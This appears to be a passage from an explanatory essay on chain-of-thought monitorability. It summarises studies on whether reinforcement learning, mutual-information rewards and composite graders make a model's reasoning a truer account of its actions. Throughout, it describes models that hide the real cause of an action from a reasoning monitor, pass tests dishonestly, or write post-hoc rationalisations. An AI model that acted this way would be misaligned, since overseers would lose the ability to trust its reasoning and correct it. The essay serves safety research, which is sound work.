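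These gains do not show that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Attention weights measure how much a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. The more monitorable versions tended to give more attention to the prompt when writing both the reasoning and the answer, but less attention to the reasoning when writing the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning mentions a hint but the answer comes straight from the prompt. The equivalent for a tool call would be a model that discusses the Celsius sample in its reasoning but copies the unit directly from the sample.

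Attention is only indirect evidence, so the researchers also changed the conclusion at the end of a draft and checked whether the answer changed to match. Versions of Qwen3-4B that scored well on this test usually scored well on monitorability too, but the two scores agreed less consistently for the smaller model. A stronger model had written many of the drafts, so the test partly measured how readily a model follows reasoning it didn't write.

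### OpenAI's study of the whole training process

The effects of outcome rewards also depend on other parts of a model's development. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI study of four influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. As proxies for monitorability, the study used how well a model performs without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains when asked.

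Some changes to the architecture improved performance without written reasoning, and so did better pretraining, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and performance without written reasoning, and argues that companies should publish this relationship for their own models. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

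A study OpenAI took part in earlier the same year found a different result for reinforcement learning. It gave models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards cut the success rate more than tenfold. In one failure, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used the word, and then used it four more times.

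Both results can be right if different kinds of reinforcement learning have different effects. Rewarding correct mathematics doesn't train a model to keep a particular word out of its reasoning. Rewarding it for following instructions might teach it to apply them to its reasoning as well, though neither study tests this. If it does, the training that made Xiong and colleagues' models easier to monitor could also make a model better at hiding things on request.

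Both proxies measure what a model can do rather than what it usually does. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. Still, three of the four influences involve no reward at all, so leaving the reasoning ungraded would not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### Paying for informative reasoning

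A developer can also reward reasoning for being informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) adds a reward for the mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much the reasoning helps to predict what the model does next:

I(O; Z | X) = E[log p(O | Z, X) − log p(O | X)]

Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and O is the output. The method estimates this quantity from groups of 16 rollouts, multiplies it by a constant, caps the result and combines it with the task reward. The final reward is therefore composite, like R2IF's.

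Suppose a model chooses Celsius in its reasoning and sends "celsius" in half of its rollouts, and chooses Fahrenheit and sends "fahrenheit" in the other half. An observer who sees only the prompt could predict the unit half the time, but could always predict it after reading the reasoning. Given the prompt, the mutual information between the reasoning and the unit is log 2, or one bit. If every rollout sends "celsius", the mutual information is zero however good the reasoning is, because the prompt alone is enough to predict the unit.

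If this reward estimates mutual information from the policy's own probabilities, it comes closer than R2IF's CER to measuring whether the output causally depends on the reasoning. CER depends on a second model's tool call. The mutual information is high only when the policy would probably have produced a different output if given the reasoning from a different rollout.

The February paper also argues on theoretical grounds that if training adds information about the output without removing any, monitorability cannot get worse for any property a monitor might look for. The paper acknowledges that training may not meet this condition. In its experiments, monitor accuracy generally rose along with mutual information.

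In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reward on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful to monitors. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had trained against a monitor, and the third had learned from synthetic documents. The reward restored most or all of the lost monitorability. In models without this damage, it also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict and steps that matter to the answer more common. In a summary with the same title, Bakker and Anwar (2026) stress that the reward needs no labels and no monitor, so there is no monitor for the model to learn to fool.

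Training can also reward disclosure directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) builds pairs of prompts with and without a planted influence. One of its three training methods is reinforcement learning with a reward based on a monitor's performance. All three methods could raise monitorability across several models and monitors. But the paper's two ways of scoring monitorability sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks, so the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

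These experiments are the strongest evidence that rewarding reasoning text doesn't always ruin it. For tool calls, though, a mutual information reward has the same limit as CER. It can reward a false justification that makes the call predictable, even if the text leaves out the true cause.

### What this implies for composite rewards

None of these experiments tests whether a composite reward for tool calls makes the reasoning a more accurate explanation of the call. The rest of this argument is therefore inference from results on coding agents and exam questions, and from the reward formulas.

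One argument in favour is that R2IF gives the model less reason to hide what it is doing than Baker and colleagues' setup did. Their agent could pass the tests dishonestly, and it lost reward if it admitted this. In R2IF, a call either matches the reference or doesn't, so the model gains nothing by concealing a wrong one. CER also doesn't penalise the model for being open. If the model writes that it is copying Celsius from the developer's sample, the student can still read the unit and send it. A reward like this favours specific reasoning, which gives a monitor more to check.

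The counterargument is that a grader still scores the text and can penalize an admission even if nobody intended it to. SMV compares the reasoning with a reference document based on the tool description. Suppose all four rollouts in a group make the correct call and have the same CER, but two of them mention the sample, which lowers one component of their similarity to the reference from 0.8 to 0.7. Their SMV scores fall by only 0.1 / 3 = 0.033. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so the advantages become −1 for the two that mention the sample and +1 for the two that don't.

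Random differences in CER would usually outweigh such a small difference within a single group. Over thousands of groups, the noise would tend to average out, but the preference for leaving out the sample would remain. Nobody has checked whether mentioning an influence lowers SMV scores, so the size of this effect is unknown and might be zero.

A judge that scores reasoning for coherence and logic, like the one Lin and colleagues used, seems riskier. A model might write "I am choosing this unit because the sample used it", which is a poor justification even when it accurately explains the choice. Marking it down would encourage post-hoc rationalisation.

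Whether a composite reward helps or harms should therefore depend on what the model can change most easily. If the call is hard and the reasoning helps to work it out, the easiest way to get more reward may be to reason better, which would tend to increase the call's causal dependence on the reasoning. If the prompt already settles the call, as it usually does for the weather query, the model can raise its score only by changing the text, which will drift towards whatever the grader scores highly.

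Grading the reasoning is also more likely to do harm when the true cause of an action would look bad to the grader, and when the grader learns about misbehaviour mainly from the reasoning. For example, an agent that issues refunds might learn that a certain phrase in a customer's email usually leads to an accepted refund. If the grader penalises reasoning that mentions the phrase but cannot tell from the refund itself that the agent relied on it, the agent gets more reward by leaving the phrase out of its reasoning, for the same reason as in the coding tasks. Checking refunds against the customer's actual purchases would reduce that incentive, because an unjustified refund would lose reward however the agent explained it.

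To reward disclosure, a developer would have to plant influences whose effects are known, as *Learning to Be Monitored* does. In the weather application, the developer could reward reasoning that names the Celsius sample when adding the sample changed the unit. The developer would also have to penalise naming the sample when it had no effect, or the model could earn the reward by mentioning every sample it saw. Even then, the model might learn to report only the kinds of influence that developers had planted.
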